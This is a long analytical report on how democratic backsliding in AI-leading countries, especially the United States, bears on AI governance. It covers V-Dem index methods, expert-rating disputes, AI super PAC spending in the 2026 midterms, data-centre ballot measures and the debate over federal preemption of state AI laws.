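# How the democratic quality of AI-leading countries affects the governance of advanced AI

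## What democratic quality means and how it is measured

Democratic quality is the degree to which citizens can choose and remove their rulers in fair elections, and to which legislatures, courts and the law restrain those rulers between elections. Several research groups score countries on it each year. It matters for advanced AI, meaning today's most capable general-purpose systems and their expected successors, because companies in only a few countries build these systems. Those countries' political institutions help decide what rules the companies must follow, who checks whether they comply, and how the state itself uses the technology. The United States matters most here because its companies lead the field and because its score on one major index fell more in 2025 than any other country's.

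### Elections, checks and the direction of change

In an electoral democracy, citizens choose their leaders in free, fair and recurring elections, and can organise and speak freely enough for those elections to be real contests. A liberal democracy also has a legislature and courts that effectively check the executive, the rule of law, and equal civil liberties. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the yearly report of the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) Institute in Gothenburg, draws roughly this distinction. A country whose government wins honest elections but then overrides the courts is only an electoral democracy.

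A country's level of democracy is distinct from whether that level is rising or falling. China ranks 171st of 179 countries on V-Dem's main index. The United States ranks 51st, still in the top third, after falling from 20th in a single year. Political scientists call such a decline democratic backsliding when officeholders cause it by gradually weakening democratic institutions. V-Dem calls movement in this direction autocratization, and Nord and colleagues count 44 countries where it was under way in 2025. The United Kingdom is one of them, though it is much more democratic than most of the others, so the label alone is a poor guide to how democratic a country is.

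The form of backsliding at issue in the United States is executive aggrandizement, a term the political scientist Nancy Bermeo popularized in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016). It occurs when an elected leader weakens the legislature, courts and agencies that limit executive power, usually gradually and often legally, without stealing an election or sending in the army. Nord and colleagues give American examples from 2025. The president signed 225 executive orders while Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all on minor matters. He dismissed independent inspectors general at 17 or more agencies, and his administration cancelled or redirected money that Congress had appropriated.

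The administration presents such acts as a return to democratic control, arguing that officials who use executive power should answer to the president because he is elected and they are not. Nord and colleagues call the constitutional theory behind this view, the unitary executive, a fringe doctrine. That label is hard to reconcile with *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the Supreme Court struck down the job protections of independent agency leaders. But a court can settle only whether an act is lawful, not how it affects democratic quality, and at least three in four of the political scientists who answered Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), a survey of academics and the public, regard the ruling as a threat to democracy.

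### What governing advanced AI consists of

The governance of advanced AI consists of four activities. Governments write rules for developers, such as those on testing, security and accident reporting. Regulators, legislators, courts and journalists oversee developers and try to find out whether they follow the rules. Governance also covers the state's own use of AI in its armed forces, police, intelligence services and civil administration. Finally, governments make agreements with one another, which are of little use unless each side can rely on the other's promise or check its conduct.

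The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI train most frontier AI systems. China comes next. Its leading developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and Xiaomi, and several of them publish their models for anyone to download. The United Kingdom has much of Google DeepMind and a government institute that tests frontier models. South Korea develops its own models and makes a large share of the memory chips that AI data centres need. This report compares these four countries throughout, and they cover nearly the whole range of V-Dem's scale.

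### How V-Dem builds the Liberal Democracy Index

V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) runs from 0 to 1. It relies mostly on expert judgement, because no official statistic shows whether a legislature would investigate a president who broke the law. Country experts, most of them with doctorates, answer such questions, usually on a scale from 0 to 4. Five or more experts typically rate each indicator independently, according to the V-Dem steering committee's release statement for the 2026 data, and 61% of the experts were born in or live in the main country they rate.

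Experts differ in strictness, so a plain average of their answers would mislead. V-Dem therefore passes the ratings through a statistical measurement model of a kind that psychologists use for test scores. In simplified form, the probability that an expert gives a score of k or lower is

Pr(score ≤ k) = Φ(γₖ − β·z)

Here z is the true level of what is being rated, such as Congress's readiness to investigate, in one country and one year. The expert's threshold between category k and the next category up is γₖ, so a strict expert has high thresholds. The parameter β measures how closely the expert's answers follow z, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. The model estimates z, β and the thresholds together and returns a best estimate of z with a range of uncertainty. To compare experts' strictness, V-Dem asks some experts to rate more than one country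 and many to score the same short descriptions of invented countries. V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026) offers the individual expert ratings for 273 indicators and scores for each expert's reliability, so outsiders can check the work.

V-Dem then combines the indicators in stages. The Electoral Democracy Index has five parts: elected officials (O), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A), suffrage (S) and freedom of expression (E). Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, set out the formula:

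Electoral index = ½ × (O × C × A × S × E) + ½ × (O/8 + C/4 + A/4 + S/8 + E/4)

Multiplying the parts treats each one as necessary, because universal suffrage does little to make a country democratic if the vote count is fraudulent. Taking a weighted sum allows strength in one part to make up for weakness in another. V-Dem's researchers see merit in both approaches and give them equal weight.

A separate liberal component covers the restraints on power. According to WeSIS's *Liberal democracy index*, an entry in a database at the University of Bremen, it is the mean of three sub-indices: equality before the law and individual liberty (14 indicators), judicial constraints on the executive (5) and legislative constraints on the executive (4). With P for the electoral index and L for the liberal component, the final step is

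LDI = 0.25 × P^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × P^1.585 × L

Coppedge and colleagues chose the exponent of 1.585 so that a country with an electoral score of 0.5, roughly the threshold of minimal electoral democracy, and a perfect liberal score of 1 would score exactly 0.5 overall. Raising 0.5 to the power 1.585 gives one third, so the three terms add up to 0.083 + 0.25 + 0.167 = 0.5. The exponent also lowers the score of a country with weak elections, no matter how good its courts are.

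For the United States in 2025, P is 0.74 and L is 0.75. Raising P to the power 1.585 gives about 0.62. The three terms are then 0.155, 0.188 and 0.233, which add up to about 0.575. V-Dem publishes 0.57, and the small difference comes from rounding the inputs. For China, P is 0.07 and L is 0.14, which gives a score of 0.04. Nearly all of that score comes from the term that contains only L, because P is so low.

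| Country, 2025 | LDI | Electoral index | Liberal component | LDI rank of 179 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 22 |
| United Kingdom | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 30 |
| United States | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 51 |
| China | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 171 |

The scores come from Nord and colleagues. South Korea's is high again only a year after V-Dem listed the country as a backslider, following a president's failed attempt at martial law. Britain and the United States are nearly level on the electoral index, and most of the difference between their scores comes from the liberal component. If the American liberal score were 0.90 and nothing else changed, the formula would give the United States 0.66, close to Britain's 0.69.

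### The American readings

The United States scored 0.79 on V-Dem's index in 2023, 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025. V-Dem's steering committee reports that the 0.18 fall in 2025 was about three times the next largest in the world that year and the largest in American history back to 1789. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly country scores in the data show a steeper one-year drop, and the steepest was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year Germany invaded. The committee gives a 68% interval of 0.51 to 0.62 for the 2025 American score. The true figure could quite easily lie outside that interval, but the whole interval is far below the 2024 estimate.

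Legislative constraints on the executive fell most, from 0.86 to 0.61. Nord and colleagues describe this as the loss of a third in one year, though the drop is 29%. The measure is based on experts' answers about what Congress would do. On a scale of 0 to 4, the indicator for whether the legislature investigates the executive in practice fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025, and the indicator for oversight of the executive fell from 3.2 to 1.4. Judicial constraints fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84. The sub-index for civil rights and equality before the law fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.82.

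V-Dem also correctly reports that the electoral components stayed stable, but the electoral index as a whole fell from 0.84 to 0.74. The fall came mainly from freedom of expression, one of the index's five parts, which dropped from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73 in 2025. Suffrage and elected officials did not change, and experts rate the conduct of elections only in election years, so the 2025 figures reuse their ratings of the 2024 vote. If the other four parts were all at the maximum of 1, a fall of 0.21 in freedom of expression would lower the electoral index by 0.13.

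The liberal component and the electoral index contributed about equally to the fall in the American LDI. Worked backwards, the formula implies a liberal component of about 0.89 in 2024. The LDI would now be about 0.66 if only that component had fallen, to 0.75, and about 0.65 if only the electoral index had fallen. The part of the drop that came through the electoral index was mostly about the press and free speech. V-Dem will not rate how the United States conducts elections under the present administration until it scores the midterms of November 2026, so its ratings cannot yet confirm the second half of the common summary that American checks failed while elections held.

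Freedom House, a research organisation in Washington, uses a simpler method. Its analysts and advisers answer 25 questions on political rights and civil liberties, give each answer up to 4 points and total the points. The United States now scores 81 out of 100, down from 84 in the early 2025 edition, and remains in the highest of three categories, "Free".

Bright Line Watch asks American political scientists to give American democracy an overall rating from 0 to 100. The mean rating was 67 in November 2024, 55 in February 2025 and 53 that April, the lowest since the surveys began in 2017. It was 54 in September 2025, 58 around the turn of the year and 57 in early spring. In the latest survey, in July 2026, 568 experts gave a mean rating of 60, the highest of the president's second term and statistically indistinguishable from the lowest of his first. The same experts had recently rated Mexico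 at 60, Poland at 63 and the United Kingdom at 83. Human forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus expect the American rating to fall to 51 by the end of the year.

### The dispute over expert ratings

All three measures depend on judgement, which some political scientists doubt is reliable enough. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked for the worldwide decline in indicators that need no expert opinion, such as how well incumbents do in elections. They found little evidence of it over the preceding decade. The difference from the judgement-based measures may arise because leaders now undermine democracy in subtle ways that these indicators miss, or because experts, after years of news about democratic decline, give lower scores for the same conduct.

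V-Dem's measurement model offers limited protection against that possibility. It can correct for one expert who is harsher than the rest, but not for all the experts on a country becoming stricter in the same year. If that happened, their thresholds, the γₖ, would rise together and low scores would become more common. Because the model treats each expert's thresholds as fixed over time, it would estimate a fall in z even if the true z had not changed.

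Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues, most of them V-Dem researchers, responded in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that objective indicators cover only a small part of what democracy means, and that choosing them also takes judgement. They also reported little evidence that coders had grown harsher. In *Measuring electoral democracy with observables* (2025), Daniel Weitzel and colleagues built a score from recorded facts, but they trained their method to reproduce V-Dem's electoral index, so the score is not a fully independent check on it.

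The American case shows the uses and limits of objective indicators. In 2024 the party that held the White House lost it and handed over power. A count of incumbent defeats would record that as healthy, but it would not show a change in Congress's willingness to investigate the following year. Some developments in 2025 can be counted, such as the dismissals of inspectors general and the numbers of executive orders (225) and laws (49). These counts fit the experts' verdict but do not prove it, because Congress may pass few laws either when it is gridlocked or when its majority agrees with the president and is content to let him act. Little and Meng's result covers a global average before 2025, so it neither confirms nor refutes a sharp fall in one country afterwards.

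A related charge is partisan bias. American academics lean towards the Democratic Party, and the experts' rating had already dropped 12 points by February 2025, within weeks of the inauguration. In the V-Dem report, Nord and colleagues write of "contempt for the judiciary" and cite trackers run by the president's critics, which does not help their case with sceptics. The steering committee's statement on the same data, by contrast, is dry and careful about uncertainty. The report carries a notice that its views are not an official position of the V-Dem project.

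Some of Bright Line Watch's figures count against a simple charge of partisan bias. In July 2026, the experts rated American democracy at 60, close to the 59 given by Republicans among the general public and well above the 50 given by Democrats. The experts had also raised their rating by seven points from its low while Donald Trump remained in office. For 2032, they expected a rating of 72 if a Democrat wins the next presidential election, 67 if a Republican wins without Trump's endorsement, and 49 if a Republican wins with it. Trump's endorsement therefore makes a difference of 18 points, compared with 5 points between a Democrat and an unendorsed Republican. This suggests that the experts are responding mostly to Trump and his allies, and much less to party. Their response could reflect a sound reading of his conduct or a settled dislike of him, and a survey cannot separate the two.

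Pessimism is easier to document. Bright Line Watch adjusts its experts' forecasts for what it calls their "record of excess pessimism". Forecasting is a different task from rating the present, but that record is a reason to treat the low estimates with some caution. V-Dem's researchers found in an earlier check that their experts' personal characteristics did not predict their ratings. The American scores are also mildly reassuring. Experts who simply wanted to mark the country down could have done so on everything they were asked to revise, but they lowered freedom of association by only 0.03 and judicial constraints by only 0.06. The unchanged election scores are not evidence here, because nobody was asked to revise them.

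It is reasonable to conclude that a decline took place, though its exact size is uncertain. Experts who use different methods agree on the direction, and the largest drops are consistent with acts in the public record.

### Why the three measures disagree

V-Dem's index fell by 24% of its starting score, Bright Line Watch's by 21% at its lowest point and Freedom House's by less than 4%. The indices disagree partly because their scores refer to different dates. V-Dem scores the situation on 31 December 2025. The Bright Line Watch score from the survey closest to that date was 58, which was 13% lower than in November 2024. By July 2026, the score was 10% lower than in November 2024.

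The way the indices combine their scores explains more of the difference between them. V-Dem multiplies its components, so two moderate declines compound. A plain average of the electoral index and the liberal component would have fallen 14%, from about 0.87 to 0.75, which is almost the decline Bright Line Watch found at the same date. Freedom House only adds its scores, which are in whole points, and usually changes one only when an event that year warrants it, so a decline of less than a full point does not affect the total.

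The measures also differ in what they cover. V-Dem measures checks on the executive separately and gives them a large place. Freedom House spreads its 100 points over many rights that changed little in 2025, from the fairness of the last election to freedom of movement. Bright Line Watch lets each respondent decide what democracy consists of. Freedom House is therefore better for judging whether Americans still live in a free country by world standards. V-Dem's sub-indices are more useful for judging whether anyone can still restrain the president, since the headline number of any of the three is a poor guide to that question.

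### Competitive elections with weaker checks

Bright Line Watch asked its experts that question directly in July 2026. Of the 568 experts, 55% said that the United States has free and fair elections but only moderate checks on those in power. Another 41% said that elections are unfairly tilted and checks are weak. Only 3% saw strong checks, and 1% thought that voters could no longer remove their rulers. The experts were divided over whether elections are fair, but nearly all agreed that checks on power are no longer strong.

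Competitive elections can survive while checks on the executive weaken, and the two may affect AI governance differently. Elections let voters punish a government for its AI policy, but only every few years, and only if they care more about that policy than about prices or immigration. Checks can constrain the government between elections. A legislature can demand to see a contract for military AI, a court can stop an unlawful order to a company, and a regulator with secure tenure can publish a finding that the president dislikes. A country that keeps competitive elections but loses many of these checks can still change its AI policy at the next election, though its voters may know less about what the government and the companies have done.

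## From public opinion to AI law: elections, lobbying, Congress and the states

Large majorities of Americans want the government to regulate AI, yet by December 2026 Congress had passed no general law on how companies build and test advanced systems. For a popular demand to become federal law, enough voters must care about it to reward or punish candidates, legislators must be willing to take on well-funded opponents, and the House, the Senate and usually the president must agree. State legislatures face fewer of these obstacles, and several have passed AI laws, so much of the American debate is about whether the federal government can override them.

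### Strong support, low priority

*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Fox News, 2026) reports that 77% of registered voters polled in May 2026 thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Asked which should come first, 80% chose protecting the public and 19% chose promoting innovation. Protecting the public was the choice of 77% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats. In September 2025, Gallup found that 80% of adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed AI development (Gold, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, CNN, 2025).

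The same public ranks AI low among the issues that matter to its vote. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, ranking it 11th of 16 issues. The economy came first with 84% and the future of democracy second with 73%. The parties do differ here, with 54% of those who preferred Democratic candidates calling AI very important, against 34% of those who preferred Republicans. Gallup placed AI and data centres tenth of eleven issues, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In a New York Times/Siena poll in October, fewer than 1% of the electorate named them as the most important issue in their congressional vote.

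In NBC's exit polls of 3 November, by contrast, 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* took this as a sign of backlash. Most of the difference comes from the form of the question. Voters asked about each issue separately can call AI a major factor and then say the same of prices, healthcare and corruption, but voters who may name only one issue almost never name AI. The Cato Institute adds that AI came last in several of NBC's exit polls, behind the cost of living and corruption.

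The forced choice is the better guide for a legislator deciding whether to act, since very few people will change their vote over AI alone. A legislator can ignore an 80% majority with little electoral risk if hardly anyone in it votes on the subject. An industry with a direct stake in the rules has strong reason to concentrate on them, and it can spend millions on a single race.

### Whose preferences become policy

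Political scientists have argued for years over whether this kind of imbalance decides American policy in general. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page gave the best-known answer in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a specific proposed change in federal policy, and recorded whether the government made the change within four years. From the answers they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile, whom they used as a stand-in for economic elites. They also scored how the most powerful interest groups lined up on each proposal. In simplified form, their model is

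Chance of adoption = a + b₁ × (median support) + b₂ × (affluent support) + b₃ × (interest-group alignment)

On its own, median support predicts policy fairly well, with a coefficient of 0.64. When the other two terms are added, b₁ falls to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while b₂ is 0.76 and b₃ is 0.56. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence. They often get the policies they want, but only because affluent people want the same ones.

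The dispute is over the word "independent". Median and affluent support have a correlation of about 0.94 in these data, so there is very little disagreement for the regression to use in estimating whose opinion counted. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, re-examined the cases and found that majorities of the rich and the middle class were on the same side of 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals. On the 185 where they split, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Peter Enns's *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) had argued that even a government that listened only to the rich would give the middle class nearly everything it asked for.

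Gilens replied that agreeing with powerful people is not the same as having power, and that people who get the policies they want this way will do so only as long as the agreement lasts. He is right, but the critics' count is more useful for predicting whether a particular law will pass. Neither camp disputes that the system strongly favours the status quo. When 80% of the public favoured a change in Gilens and Page's data, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time.

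Gilens and Page's model implies that the 80% majority for AI safeguards adds almost nothing to the chance of a law, and that affluent voters and organised lobbies will decide whether one passes. The critics' results imply that income is not the obstacle. Support for safeguards varies little by party, so affluent voters probably share it. If they do, a bill would have about the same chance as any other popular proposal, somewhat less than even.

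AI is an awkward case for both camps, though. Its industry is divided, so the interest-group term could be close to zero. The largest donors are billionaires, while Gilens and Page use a person at the 90th income percentile to represent the "elite". Their data don't directly measure how much influence a handful of people can have by spending $25 million each.

### The money in the 2026 midterms

The midterm elections of November 2026 were a rough test, because both sides of the argument had money. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that started in August 2025, wants light federal rules that override state laws. Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate their spending with candidates. The network's largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.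 Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* quotes the network's leaders as saying that state laws like New York's would "handcuff" the whole country's ability to lead in AI.

Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded the rival network, Public First, to support candidates who want stricter rules. It had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, when Scripps News published *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). So the network that appears to side with voters on this question also depends on funding from an AI company.

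Published spending totals for the two networks conflict. Bloomberg reported, in an article NDTV Profit carried after the election, that Public First had spent more than $63 million, by the group's own numbers, and Leading the Future at least $54 million, which adds up to more than $117 million. But *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a total of $79 million for all AI super PACs, based on a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Two other counts cover only the primaries: The Intercept's analysis of Federal Election Commission (FEC) records, cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), and TechCrunch's figure for Leading the Future, cited in *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* (UA.News).

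| Sum | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $63 million or more | Public First, all midterm spending, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
| $54 million or more | Leading the Future, all midterm spending | NDTV Profit |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $50.7 million | Both networks, primaries only | HR NEWS |
| $27.4 million | Leading the Future, primaries only | UA.News |

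White's tracker covers only contests for Congress, which probably explains most of the gap. Leading the Future put over $2 million into the race for governor of Florida, and Public First passed $3 million to another committee that supported Scott Wiener, a California state senator running for Congress. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm, which can run advertisements about issues without naming its donors. Federal races account for about $37 million of the network's $54 million ($27.4 million in primaries and roughly $10 million in the general election), leaving about $17 million unexplained. For claims about a particular contest, sums that reporters took from FEC filings are more reliable than a group's own total. White's *Election results* page gives a larger figure, $112 million for the general election, but that includes the cryptocurrency industry's money as well as AI's.

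Candidates backed by Leading the Future won 41 of 48 congressional races, with two still uncalled when Bloomberg counted, and those backed by Public First won 10 of 17. These rates are weak evidence of influence. Leading the Future spread its general-election money over many safe seats, where its candidates would have won anyway. Some of the candidates it backed also do not share its aims. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails", and Byron Donalds, whom it helped in Florida, publicly supported state AI rules that its donors oppose.

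The two networks opposed each other in several primaries. Their biggest fight came in June, over the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, lost after Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district's voters did not have to choose between regulation and the industry's position. That and the larger spending for Bores weaken the case, made by many people, that the result proved the industry could destroy a critic.

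The victory also cost Leading the Future support. Bloomberg reports that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and that Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Its biggest general-election bet failed too. Together with a closely linked super PAC, it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, whose opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". (Bloomberg's figure of $4.1 million for the same race probably leaves out part of the linked group's money.)

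The midterms therefore lend little support to the idea that AI money can buy elections at will. They are weaker evidence about deterrence, which may matter more, because election results don't show when a legislator decides not to sponsor a bill. According to the Intercept, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races, so most of it reached candidates early, when they were still forming their positions. Transformer reported that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, was considering a weaker version of the RAISE Act shortly after the first advertisements against Bores. In December 2025 she signed the law on condition that the legislature narrow it. The timing is consistent with intimidation, but equally consistent with ordinary lobbying and a wish to match California's law.

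### Data centres and the national swing

Voters in dozens of towns and cities voted directly on data centres, the large buildings full of chips where companies train and run AI systems. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* counted 41 local measures on 3 November, and voters favoured new restrictions or requirements in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand residents.

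Other reports give 43, 44 or 45 for the same day, because trackers differ on what counts as a data-centre measure and some counted before all results were in. Ballotpedia's figures for the year, reported in Chen (2026), *Election results 2026*, are compatible with the count of 41. They show that voters decided 47 measures, 46 of them in favour of greater limits. *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (Common Dreams, 2026) mentions six earlier measures, all of which went for limits. Adding those six to both the day's total and the number for limits gives 47 and 46.

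These votes show that public feeling can become law quickly when voters decide directly. However, the measures regulate land and electricity, not how developers test models. A typical measure caps new facilities at 25 megawatts or pauses approvals for 180 days. Outright bans are less common, though Urbana and Hubbard in Ohio approved them with about three-quarters of the vote. The result can differ when elected officials decide. Maine's legislature voted in April to halt permits for large data centres until November 2027, but the Democratic governor, Janet Mills, vetoed the bill.

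Democrats also won both chambers of Congress, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The result does not establish that voters gave lawmakers a mandate on AI, though Lau, Frame and colleagues write that they appear to have done so. Democrats gained seats almost everywhere, including a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932, in a year when voters were unhappy about living costs and a war with Iran. A swing that large elects candidates with all kinds of views on AI, and it would have defeated many of the industry's allies even if data centres had not been an issue.

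In the closest races, most Republicans who received money from either AI network lost, including the ones Public First supported for wanting more regulation. If AI had driven the results, that position should have helped them, so party explains the pattern better.

Data centres were about as prominent an issue in Ohio, the most tempting counterexample, as in states with less fierce fights over them. Sherrod Brown built his Senate campaign there on opposing data centres and won a state that Donald Trump had carried three times, but 55% of Ohio's voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, against 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi. In FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, warns against concluding that data centres directly caused the candidates' losses, since his own polling ties the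 subject to household bills.

A better test would compare Democrats with different AI positions in similar districts, adjusting for how each district usually votes. Without that test, the safest conclusion is that hostility to the AI industry did not hurt candidates in 2026 and may have helped them.

### The attempts to override state law

State legislatures have passed AI laws without waiting for Congress. California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who disclose dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows much the same approach, and Illinois now has a frontier safety law too. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 instead addressed discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, and it put duties on both the companies that build such systems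 and those that use them.

Federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption, but Congress must normally act first. In 2025, Republican leaders tried to preempt state AI rules through a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing those rules. Because Senate rules limit such bills to spending and revenue, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tied a version of the ban to broadband grants, so that states that heavily regulated AI companies would lose access to $500 million. Democrats said the wording also endangered the $42.45 billion already in the programme. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1 (*Scalise*, Broadband Breakfast, 2025). This was a heavy defeat, although the margin exaggerates the opposition, since a compromise had just collapsed and Cruz himself voted for removal.

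Supporters tried again that autumn through the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. Trump argued that a "patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" would let China catch up. Democrats and several Republican governors and lawmakers objected, and by early December the House majority leader had given up on using that bill.

On 11 December 2025 Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous, and other agencies to look for ways to challenge them or withhold grants. He also asked his staff to draft a bill for Congress that would spare state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and the state's own use of AI. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) records objections from both parties. Florida's Republican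 governor, Ron DeSantis, said an executive order could not block the states, and California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, accused Trump of trying to enrich himself and his associates.

DeSantis was right that the executive branch cannot preempt state law by itself, as Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026) explains. The order's plan to challenge state laws in court is largely unobjectionable. The administration believes that some of these laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce, and a judge can decide whether they do. The threat to withhold money is harder to defend. It made broadband funds that Congress had appropriated depend on a state's AI laws, five months after the Senate had voted almost unanimously to drop a similar condition. The president was pursuing by order what Congress had refused to enact, which resembles executive aggrandizement,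 even though much of the plan later stalled.

The White House published its recommendations to Congress on 20 March 2026. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes a non-binding, four-page document in which the administration prefers uniform national rules, existing agencies over a new AI regulator, and enforcement aimed at demonstrable harm. In *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (2026), the consumer advocate Laura MacCleery complained that the recommendations would remove state protections and put almost nothing in their place. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, supports preemption, but he told Roll Call that "you can't preempt something with nothing" had been the chief objection to the 2025 moratorium.

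In June, two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a draft bill that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI but still let them regulate how people use it (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and the most powerful models would have to publish safety plans, pay licensed independent auditors to check them every six months, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, conducts a cyberattack or takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight. In some respects,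 these rules go further than California's, which require no outside audits. In July, the sponsors moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

Colorado replaced its AI Act under pressure from several sources. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the law. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. MacCleery, writing two months earlier, when the outline was already clear, says the new version drops the duty of care, the ban on algorithmic discrimination and the impact assessments, and she blames more than 150 industry lobbyists. The federal suit cannot fully explain the change, because Polis had voiced doubts when he signed the original law in 2024 and the legislature had already postponed it in 2025.

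By December 2026, no action by the administration had legally displaced a state AI law. In July, the Federal Trade Commission had proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, responded that the commission has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). At the federal level, companies' main general safety commitments remained voluntary, including those in the September White House Accord.

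Trahan had taken over the lead in Congress. In November she proposed changing the FRONTIER Act to "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws and let stronger ones stand. Democratic support for the bill was growing, but its Republican support was in doubt because Obernolte had not agreed to the change.

### One national rule or many state laws

Companies argue that a single rule would be more practical because a model is the same product in every state, and fifty definitions of it would mean fifty sets of paperwork. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, gives an example from online safety, where some laws require a service to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data it would need to do so. Large companies can afford lawyers to sort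 this out, but small ones may leave the state.

Critics of preemption tend to overlook a democratic argument for national rules. A developer will often apply the strictest important state's rules everywhere, because training a separate model for each market makes no sense. The Cato Institute objects that a Colorado or California law can then become federal regulation in practice. Voters in Ohio have no say in electing California's legislature, but they do help elect Congress, which could set rules for the whole country.

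State lawmakers reply that Congress has not settled the matter. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, calls the states "laboratories of democracy" that can try different approaches and give Congress examples to copy. His view has some support, since California had already adopted both the $500 million revenue threshold and the duty to publish a safety plan that appear in Obernolte and Trahan's draft. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state borders to the federal government, but he opposes a three-year freeze on state law because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

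For frontier safety, a national standard would be better than several state ones, as the industry argues, provided that it imposes real requirements. The states' strongest argument is that if Congress freezes state law and then fails to update its own, nobody can respond to a new danger. A federal minimum that states can exceed would largely remove that risk, though courts would still have to decide when a state law counts as "more protective", and companies would lose some of the uniformity they want. Preemption by itself is a poor indicator of democratic decline, because a Congress that votes openly to set one rule is doing its job, even if the rule is weak.

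### A gridlock older than the backsliding

Congress's failure to regulate technology began long before the fall in the American democracy scores. In 2022 a House committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. In 2023 the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, held a series of private forums on AI with company heads and researchers. A policy roadmap followed in 2024, but Congress passed no general AI statute. In July 2024 the Senate passed a child-safety bill for online platforms by 91 votes to 3, but the House never passed it.

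Congress passed no frontier AI law before or after V-Dem sharply lowered its score for legislative constraints in 2025. There is no reason to expect the score to track lawmaking, since none of its indicators measures how many laws a legislature passes. Gilens and Page's data end in 2002, when V-Dem rated American democracy well above its present level. If money distorts policy as they believe, it was already doing so when most experts considered the United States a healthy democracy.

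President Biden bypassed Congress with an executive order on AI in 2023, which MacCleery describes as "written in sand". Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. This large change in AI governance came from an ordinary transfer of power after an election, and a healthy democracy would have allowed it too.

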